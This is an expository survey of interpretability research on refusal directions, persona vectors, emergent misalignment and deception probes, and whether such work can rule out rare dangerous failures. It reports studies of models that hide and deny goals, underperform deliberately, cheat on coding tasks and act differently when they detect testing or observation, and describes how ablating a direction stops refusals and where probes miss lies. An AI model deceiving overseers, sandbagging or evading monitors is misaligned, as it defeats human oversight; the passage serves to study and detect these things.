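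The strictest guarantee is a mathematical proof about the model's behaviour on every input. Checking inputs one by one is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. A compact proof uses an explanation of the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. For example, if one head always copies the subject's grammatical number, the proof can treat all singular subjects together.

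The remainder makes such proofs difficult. Suppose the main circuit always adds 2.4 to the agreement gap, and all we know about the 10,000 other components is that each adds or subtracts at most 0.01. Their true total might be 0.6, but the worst case is −100, so the proof cannot establish that the model ever chooses the right verb. Tightening the bound requires examining the components in detail, which makes the proof longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted proofs of this kind for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They identify a related problem as a key challenge: when errors have no structure that an explanation could exploit, they compound and loosen the bound.

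The remainder's composition therefore matters more for a guarantee than its size. If it consists of narrow heuristics or exceptions in the language, each new description can replace many separate checks. But thousands of unrelated side effects that happen to cancel may have no description much shorter than the full list, in which case a compact proof would require a model trained to have fewer of them.

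## Measurements of refusal, deception and persona traits inside models

Researchers who study refusal, deception and personality traits often use another language model to score the answers. Grammar studies mostly counted neurons, heads or features, whereas studies of refusal and personality usually count directions in the residual stream. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the stream's entries, and a model's activations can lie far along it or not at all. For example, the main agreement head in pythia-1b encodes the subject's number along one direction in its output.

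### Refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depended on a single direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One direction was therefore enough to control refusal, but other directions might also control it.

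Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for additional refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. In every model, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions that each influenced refusal. Mixtures of these directions with positive weights also influenced refusal. In the larger groups, the weakest mixtures had much less effect, especially in small models.

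Perpendicular directions can still depend on one another, because later layers may compute one from the other. When the researchers erased one direction, another often weakened in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test, though those found later tended to have less effect on refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, four independent directions together had a larger effect than the single direction found by the older method, and adding more made little difference.

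This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but the number is uncertain. The researchers optimised every direction on the same sample answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A search for anything that can control refusal may also find directions that a model seldom uses.

Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Estimates for the same kind from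 fresh prompts had a similarity of about 0.96 or higher, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences.

The table shows what share of a model's refusals disappeared without a given direction.

| Direction estimated from | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal (lowest of 11) | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| One kind of refusal (median) | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| One kind of refusal (highest of 11) | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
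| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction accounted for all but 13 to 31 per cent of refusals. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a substantial common component. Geometry makes this plausible. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, and all the parts are perpendicular, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

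Counting refusals hides partial weakening, much as measuring accuracy did for grammatical agreement. The counts also depend on the test prompts. On another set of prompts, the direction for harmful requests accounted for nearly all safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the non-safety categories.

Adding a direction gave much simpler results. The researchers used test prompts on which the unaltered models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, a strong enough addition made the model refuse at least 85 per cent of each kind. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. In Gemma, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person always led to refusals about the model's limitations, while several others always led to refusals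 about safety.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to see what the directions have in common. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each fired on refused requests than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, and only 300 to 350 others appeared on any list. They describe this as a reusable core with a tail of features for particular styles and subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

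The size of this core is uncertain. A fixed list of 1,000 features can include many that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones, and most lists used the same harmless requests for comparison. By another test the core is tiny, since adding only the top ten features for one kind of refusal raised refusals much as adding a whole direction did.

A feature's label depends on the data. One feature seemed to detect requests for malware and private information in one set of prompts, but requests to translate or transcribe an attached file in another.

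The search may also have missed components that matter only after others fail. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found "hydra" features for refusal that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed. These resemble the backup heads for names, and they too might respond in proportion to the suppression rather than switch on all at once.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a personality trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher collects a model's answers under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it, then subtracts the average activations:

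persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to measure the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' vectors predicted how training on narrow data would change a model's personality.

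However, the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If sycophantic answers also contain more exclamation marks, the vector partly encodes exclamation marks. The method also works for many traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted vectors for 240, including "speculative" and "acerbic". Extracting a vector is therefore weak evidence that a model handles the trait with one mechanism.

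Results on new inputs are mixed. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), some traits hardly appeared when researchers added the corresponding vectors, and success on a new task depended on how naturally the trait fitted it. Effects weakened as they combined more traits. The researchers also warn that a vector does not reliably measure its trait on data unlike the data it was extracted from.

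*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that a steered model's words and strategy could diverge. An experimenter who scored only the words could therefore overestimate how much the model's strategy had changed. The paper also found that adding and subtracting a vector did not have equal and opposite effects.

The standard method does not work at all on some traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), researchers could still steer one such trait with a vector from a related fine-tuned model. A trait's response to steering depended on what training had already cultivated or suppressed, so the researchers reject the common comparison of traits to sliders.

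*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through pretraining. It found the vectors informative at different stages, but it focused on cases where steering worked, so it cannot show how often steering fails.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects ranging from health to car maintenance.

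They then searched for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, added each one to the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

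Adding the toxic persona feature to the original model produced malicious answers 57 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 71 per cent for models fine-tuned on bad advice. On this measure, one feature appears to reproduce nearly the whole effect of fine-tuning. But it did not increase factual errors, which the fine-tuned models made on 61 to 92 per cent of the relevant tests. None of the ten features produced errors on more than 22 per cent of those tests.

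No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviours. Combinations of features might do better, but Wang and colleagues say understanding how the features interact may require circuit-level work.

The toxic persona feature did generalise as a warning sign. It separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. It also became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero on the main misalignment test. The feature's activity also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

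A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that became less active. One seems to represent the model's usual helpful-assistant persona, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent. Weakening the toxic persona feature also suppresses misalignment, so suppressing a behaviour by changing one feature does not show that the feature is its only cause.

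Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in several separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models.

The effect still varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, partly predicted this variation from a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning. A full explanation would therefore need to include both the shared direction and what the model had already learned about each question.

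### Deception

A deception probe is a classifier that scores a model's activations for dishonesty. Researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For practical use, the share of lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell whether a model's instructions called for honesty or deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. But it sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

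Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the resulting probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, barely better than guessing. The lowest score is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies. For example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie. It also flagged innocuous fiction.

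The best single alternative raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Separate probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets. Probes therefore detected the kind of lie they were trained on but did not transfer well to other kinds. Some of the near-perfect performance within datasets could come from incidental features of the data rather than from dishonesty.

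More varied training helps considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 types and trained probes that draw on several layers, in some cases across many tokens. They define a lie narrowly, as a statement that the model takes to be false. In nearly all the training examples, the conversation or common knowledge showed which statements were false.

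The probes still worked on lies that the text alone could not reveal. The researchers studied models that they or others had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A model without that goal could truthfully give the same denial. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight such models, although earlier work had found probes ineffective on seven of those eight.

| Study | Kind of lie | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms |
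|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Lying on instruction in a game | 0.984 | Not reported |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | Not reported |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denying a hidden sales goal to business customers | 0.997 | 94% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | The same denial to users of the free version | 0.75 | 2% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denying a goal of underperforming at mathematics | 0.63 | Not reported |

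The model with the sales goal steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. When it denied the goal to free users, the probe caught no more of the denials than random flagging would. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona does not believe it has the goal, so its denials would not be lies by their definition. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would still miss the goal.

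The researchers also tested a method without a probe. They asked the model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. On the hidden-goal models, this did about as well as their most complex probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The probe might therefore be using the same information that shapes the model's answer to that question, and this possibility limits what we can conclude about the mechanism.

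*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs. Its probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but detected only 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent.

Gemini wrote the statements, but this probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, recorded while that model processed the transcripts. The probe can therefore detect signs of deception in text, but it provides no evidence about how Gemini produced the deception.

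False alarms matter most when lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were lies, a probe that caught 94 per cent of them at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 94 lies and about 2,000 honest responses.

### Why a direction is weaker evidence than a circuit

Suppose two models refuse a request whenever their activation along some direction, r, exceeds 1. They compute r differently:

model A: r = 2 if the request would help someone cause harm, otherwise 0

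model B: r = 2 if the request contains a word from a list of dangerous words, otherwise 0

In both models, r perfectly predicts refusal. Setting r to 0 stops all refusals and setting it to 2 causes them, so r is necessary and sufficient for refusal. But when someone asks for a bath bomb recipe, model A answers and model B refuses. Experiments on r alone cannot reveal this difference in advance, because the difference lies in the components that write to r.

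The direction could equally be a sum, formed late in the model, of the outputs of a thousand detectors, each for a different sort of request. One number would still control the behaviour, but predicting the behaviour on new requests would require describing all thousand detectors.

Some evidence suggests that refusal directions do appear late. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a direction for harmfulness, found at the end of the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, found at the tokens that follow. A model could still represent a request as harmful when its refusal was suppressed. Joad and colleagues looked for features only at the token just before the answer, and acknowledge that their analysis leaves out earlier, input-driven features.

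Adding a direction provides even weaker evidence, as the near-blanket refusals in Joad and colleagues' experiment suggest. If the addition is strong enough to override the model's usual computation, it cannot show how that computation works.

A circuit study has to identify the components that write to the direction. Haseeb and Tahir tried this for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they found a direction at layer 23 that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then patched each of 368 earlier attention heads into the original model and kept the five that moved its activations furthest along that direction.

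Three of these five heads were the same in all three models. To test how all five affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced | Share of the shift along the direction from the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
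| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

Five heads accounted for 41 to 75 per cent of the misaligned answers. The last column compares the shift that these heads together caused in the original model with the full difference between the two models, measured on ten other prompts. Roughly half to four-fifths of that difference remained unexplained and must depend on the other heads or on the MLPs, which the search did not cover.

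The three shared heads also functioned similarly in each model. When Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one model to another, they restored on average between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's preference between fixed answers.

The behavioural test used only nine prompts, and Haseeb and Tahir do not claim that the circuit is complete or minimal. The heads may also be passing on changes that began in earlier layers. Still, the result lets us predict what happens when particular components change, which a direction alone does not. *SafeSeek* (2026) similarly argues that earlier methods for studying safety behaviour tend to find disconnected components instead of complete circuits.

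A few components can account for much of a model's judgement. In Ahmad and colleagues' models, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the true/false judgements. That evidence came from intervening on the neurons themselves, whereas a probe that recognises lies does not show that a similarly small set of neurons produces them.

### Traits created for an experiment

Researchers usually induce the traits they study, which may make the traits unusually simple. Haseeb and Tahir trained their models for only 337 to 397 steps, adding a rank-32 update to each weight matrix. Such an update can change the matrix's output along at most 32 directions. Its effects on later computation can be more complicated, but part of the traits' simplicity may come from the training method.

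The traits can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 17.7 per cent of the time, but fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced this to 0.1 per cent. A disposition that a model acquired through long training in many situations might be harder to remove and depend on more features.

Telling a model to lie does not reliably make it lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models told to lie failed to do so in 29 to 41 per cent of the dataset, depending on their size, and sometimes gave the right answer instead. If researchers labelled these responses as lies without checking them, their probe would learn to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

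Fine-tuning can fail in a similar way. The model trained to underperform at mathematics denied having this goal, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that it did not necessarily represent the goal as its own when questioned. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The score of 0.63 may therefore be due more to a badly chosen test case than to a failure of the probe.

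Parts of a mechanism can exist before a short training run makes its effects visible. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many personas from ordinary text and that fine-tuning amplifies one of them. If so, the persona could be as well established as any natural trait, and only its influence on the model's answers would be recent. Longer training also does not always make a mechanism more complex, as the agreement circuit in pythia-1b became smaller as training continued.

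Refusal is less artificial, because developers train it into the models that people use. Joad and colleagues also cite evidence that models refuse some requests even before this training. Deception that arises as a by-product of other training would be a harder test. A possible starting point is Wang and colleagues' model, which learned to cheat on coding tasks because its training rewarded cheating, and also became more deceptive in other situations. Researchers could look for the components behind that deception and check whether models that learned to lie from explicit examples use the same ones.

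## Does the result for grammar carry over to safety-relevant dispositions?

The case for expecting trouble with dispositions argues from an easy behaviour to harder ones:

1. Agreement is simple, well specified and easy to test.
2. Language models nonetheless handle it with mechanisms that are partly redundant and long-tailed.
3. Dispositions such as honesty are less well specified and depend on more context.
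4. Dispositions will therefore resist compact explanation at least as much as agreement does.

The conclusion also assumes that when people find a behaviour hard to specify, its mechanism is hard to describe. But either can be hard without the other. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a precise question, yet no short procedure answers it quickly. People can argue for hours about what counts as rude, but a model's rudeness might depend on one internal switch. An auditor studying honesty has to explain the model's own tendency, which may be crude, rather than the human concept.

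Agreement is also harder to compute than to state. Yao and colleagues note that a subject can be any distance from its verb, so a statistical model that looks back only a few words cannot solve the task. Refusing a request that names a nerve agent may take less computation than finding the subject of a long sentence. If so, a disposition need not be as complicated as agreement.

### Whether agreement is compact after all

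The small agreement circuit in pythia-1b is the best evidence against the second premise. A compact agreement mechanism would give no reason to expect dispositions to be hard to explain. But the circuit is incomplete and works poorly after an adverb, so it shows how the model usually chooses a verb form without predicting every choice.

The search for circuits may also cause some of the apparent mess. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model reads A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training text. They ran an automatic search three times for each band, and three times for a mixture, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search tries deleting each connection between components in turn and keeps those that matter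 to the output.

The 75 resulting circuits differed between bands, which could suggest that the models had separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens, but they also differed between repeated runs on the same band. The connections found for one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on agreement had a similar result in all five models.

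The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, so the method can find real differences. But it compared connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so it could have missed differences between features inside a block.

Redundancy can produce this pattern. If two connections carry the same information, the search can delete either one but must then keep the other. Ten such pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good circuits, and small differences between test sentences determine which one the search returns. But the description "one connection from each of these ten pairs" covers all of them.

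Redundancy therefore adds parts to the list without making the explanation much longer. A long tail of unrelated contributions would lengthen it more, but the evidence for such a tail in grammatical agreement is weaker. Changing the units of analysis or the test can shrink the tail considerably, so the second premise is only half established.

### Frequent and rare behaviours

The mechanisms for agreement might be unusually messy because agreement is so common. Suppose an extra neuron lowers a model's loss by 0.01 each time a behaviour comes up. If that happens once every 20 tokens, the neuron lowers the average loss by 0.0005. If it happens once every million tokens, the reduction is 50,000 times smaller. Training would then produce many small mechanisms for a common behaviour and a single crude one for a rare behaviour. If so, agreement is one of the hardest behaviours to explain, and a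 rare disposition could be much easier.

The little evidence available suggests the opposite. In pythia-1b, the agreement circuit shrank as training continued. Yao and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later replaces that solution with a simpler, more general one. A disposition that a model rarely uses could remain diffuse, as the agreement circuit was early in training.

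In the copying task, the circuits for low-frequency tokens were also systematically larger than those for common ones. This is weak evidence about dispositions, because the larger circuits did not seem to compute anything different, and because the finding concerns the frequency of tokens rather than of behaviours.

French would allow a better test, because participle agreement with an earlier object is much rarer than subject-verb agreement, yet a transformer can learn both. Running the same circuit search on both in one model would show whether the rarer kind needs fewer components. The two kinds also differ in grammar, so the test would need several such pairs.

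### One cause for many behaviours

Developers often add dispositions late in training, using far fewer examples than a model needs to learn a language, so many behaviours could share one cause, as the "toxic persona" feature in emergent misalignment suggests. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a related point about good behaviour in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he writes that training at the level of character and identity "is surprisingly powerful and generalizes well" (quoted in notes by Lockwood).

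This is a serious objection. If a model acquires a character that governs its behaviour in hundreds of situations, a short description of that character could predict much of that behaviour. Grammatical agreement is not a close parallel, because a model learns it gradually from an enormous number of verbs.

But a shared cause explains only why the behaviours change together, not when the cause operates. One model might start deceiving people after a single trigger phrase, and another after any of ten thousand cues, even if the same persona causes the deception in both.

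Some dispositions seem to depend on context in this way. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test. Astra also wrote out much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading it. A tendency to behave differently under observation could be controlled by one simple switch and still depend on a very long list of cues that the model uses to recognise a test.

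Researchers can make a disposition less vague by asking a narrower question. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), the question for monitoring is whether a model is knowingly taking high-stakes actions against its developers' wishes. This is easier to score than honesty because it excludes white lies and fiction, but it also excludes some dangers. A reader of the post pointed out that a model could do harm while trying to help, and a search for hostile intentions would then find nothing.

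The results for grammar therefore leave open whether dispositions are at least as hard to explain as grammar, but they do show that a short account can pass many tests and still leave out working parts. For at least some uses, a short account of deception therefore needs separate evidence that it omits nothing important.

### Detecting, changing and ruling out

An auditor needs only a sign of a trait to detect it. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, although nobody had a full account of the model.

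Even a weak detector can be enough to reveal a trait that appears often. If a detector catches 60 per cent of deceptive runs and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The calculation fails if all ten runs involve a kind of deception that the detector always misses.

To change a trait, researchers need to find a part of the model that influences it. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. Amplifying one feature was still enough to make the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations, and the researchers could see that this worked without knowing what the rest did.

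Ruling a trait out, by contrast, requires a claim about every input the model might receive. One example is enough to prove that a model sometimes deceives people, but a model that has answered honestly in every test might still deceive someone on an input nobody has tried. Proving that a trait has been completely removed is difficult for the same reason.

Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before they could be sure they had not missed a deception circuit. One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could get round the problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest.

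Another reader replied that existing explanations accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they addressed. The pythia-1b circuit has since done better by its own measures, but only on agreement. Nanda's reply describes a problem that would remain even if 99.9 per cent were explained. The features in such a reconstruction might not mean quite what their labels suggest, and their exact values could carry further information. The understood part would also contain a very long tail of heuristics, each sensible alone, that might combine into something unexpected.

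### One failure in a million

Suppose a model fails dangerously on one prompt in a million, and researchers have an account that correctly predicts its behaviour on 99.9 per cent of prompts. In a billion prompts, the model fails dangerously on 1,000, and the account fails to predict its behaviour on a million, which could include all 1,000 dangerous failures.

| Share of prompts covered | Prompts left out, per billion | Failures that could be among them |
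|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.99999% | 100 | 100 |

If a model fails on fewer than one prompt in a million, raising coverage from 90 to 99.9999 per cent does not guarantee that the account predicts any of the failures. That is guaranteed only when the share of prompts left out is smaller than the share on which the model fails. Researchers might by luck find the failures at much lower coverage, but they could not tell this from the coverage figure.

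An average effect can hide the failure even more thoroughly. Suppose a model has an agreement gap of 3.0 on every prompt except one in a million, where the gap is −3.0. The exception lowers the average by only 0.000006, or 0.0002 per cent, so an account that ignored it would appear almost perfect.

A thousand failures hardly matter if each is a wrong verb, but they matter a great deal if each helps someone build a weapon. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that risks often arise in such edge cases and that a compressed explanation tends to leave them out. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explaining something encourages people to look for general patterns and overlook the exceptions.

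Ordinary testing can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate without explaining how the model works. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, testing it on 3 million random prompts gives about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, since (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 is about 0.05. With 100,000 prompts, the chance is under 10 per cent. The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Attackers search for prompts that cause failures, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may fail only in real use.

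An explanation could make the failure easier to find. If it identified a mechanism that operates only when a prompt mentions a particular subject, testers could concentrate their tests on that subject. They would still need to test prompts that the explanation doesn't cover.

### When removal leaves another route

Redundancy makes a rare failure harder to eliminate. Suppose mechanism A produces all 1,000 failures, but mechanism B can produce 900 of them when A is absent. Ablating A would then prevent only 100 failures. Compensation in GPT-2's name task was similarly large.

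Removing A could look more successful than it is. If the test prompts all come from the 100 cases that B cannot handle, the failure will be gone from every one of them. A monitor that reads A's activity will also stop detecting the failure, because A no longer works, even though the model still fails through B. The removal would then have reduced the researchers' ability to detect the failure more than it reduced the failure itself.

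Finding both mechanisms is hard when a search returns only one sufficient circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers have increasingly questioned whether each task has a single circuit. One paper it cites for this is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other organisations.

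*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends identifying stable structure by repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. To eliminate a behaviour, it makes more sense to collect the routes from every run, remove them all and search again, because a route that appears in one run out of ten may be the one left after the common ones are removed. Finding no routes in the new search would still not prove that none remain.

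The difficulty would be smaller if compensating components respond in proportion to what an experimenter removes, as Ahmad and colleagues found, but researchers would still have to know that B existed. Redundancy can be useful when the behaviour is desirable, because a model with several routes to refusal should be harder to turn into one that never refuses.

Further training can make an old result unreliable, as when one run of pythia-410m replaced its agreement neurons. Replying to a reader, Nanda was not very worried about models that keep learning after release, and expected interpretations to break only if the later learning used a sizeable fraction of the total training compute. Researchers could then repeat the analysis. That may be enough for detecting common traits, but any guarantee that a trait is absent would also have to be established again.

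### How much safety to expect from interpretability

Amodei's 2025 essay was optimistic mainly about detection. Its long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the goal of making it able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A long tail of rare failures need not prevent either, because neither requires finding every problem. The essay also suggests, more ambitiously, that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), which would require a claim about every prompt.

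Nanda also used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's outputs will achieve it for systems far more intelligent than people. The figure is a success rate for safeguards, so explaining 99.9 per cent of a model's behaviour would not meet this standard.

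Nanda recommends combining imperfect checks that fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of deceptive models and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. If both miss the same models, the second check adds nothing. An internal check could therefore be useful even if it is no better than a behavioural one.

The results for Astra have since weakened two of the other checks in such a combination. Nanda had already noted that models can tell when they are being tested, but regarded reading their written reasoning as an easier first step than interpretability. If models write less when they know someone is reading, internal evidence becomes more valuable by comparison, though no more reliable.

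Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic about whether mechanisms can be explained at all. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, about a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is much weaker against a short explanation of one disposition. A model that needs a terabyte for its knowledge of the world could still have a simple rule for when to refuse.

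They propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and point out that models often keep much of their behaviour after whole layers are removed. Studying these patterns may well be a better way to detect and change traits. But a pattern that summarises thousands of neurons is also a compression, so their warning about lost edge cases applies to it too.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda explains that the team no longer aims for complete understanding and prefers tasks where it can measure success. One reason is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also describes becoming "a big convert to probes".

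Despite that enthusiasm, Nanda would be shocked if probes could detect things with more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model is not deceptive.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that a useful tool is not necessarily an explanation. Some newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in words, and the description could say that the model was thinking about being tested when its activations contained no such thought. Developers who use these tools for detection can measure how often this happens on cases where they know the answer, but they have no such cases for ruling out an unknown trait.

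Amodei's main change of mind is about the pace of AI development. The 2025 essay compared progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement in capabilities, because AI systems that help build their successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants the time partly for interpretability.

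In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it. He accepts that the risks of AI can never be precisely zero but says the right choices can make them very small. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Partial explanations could support Amodei's view by helping developers find and fix common problems. But to show how small the remaining risk is, developers would also need evidence about the rare cases that the explanations leave out.
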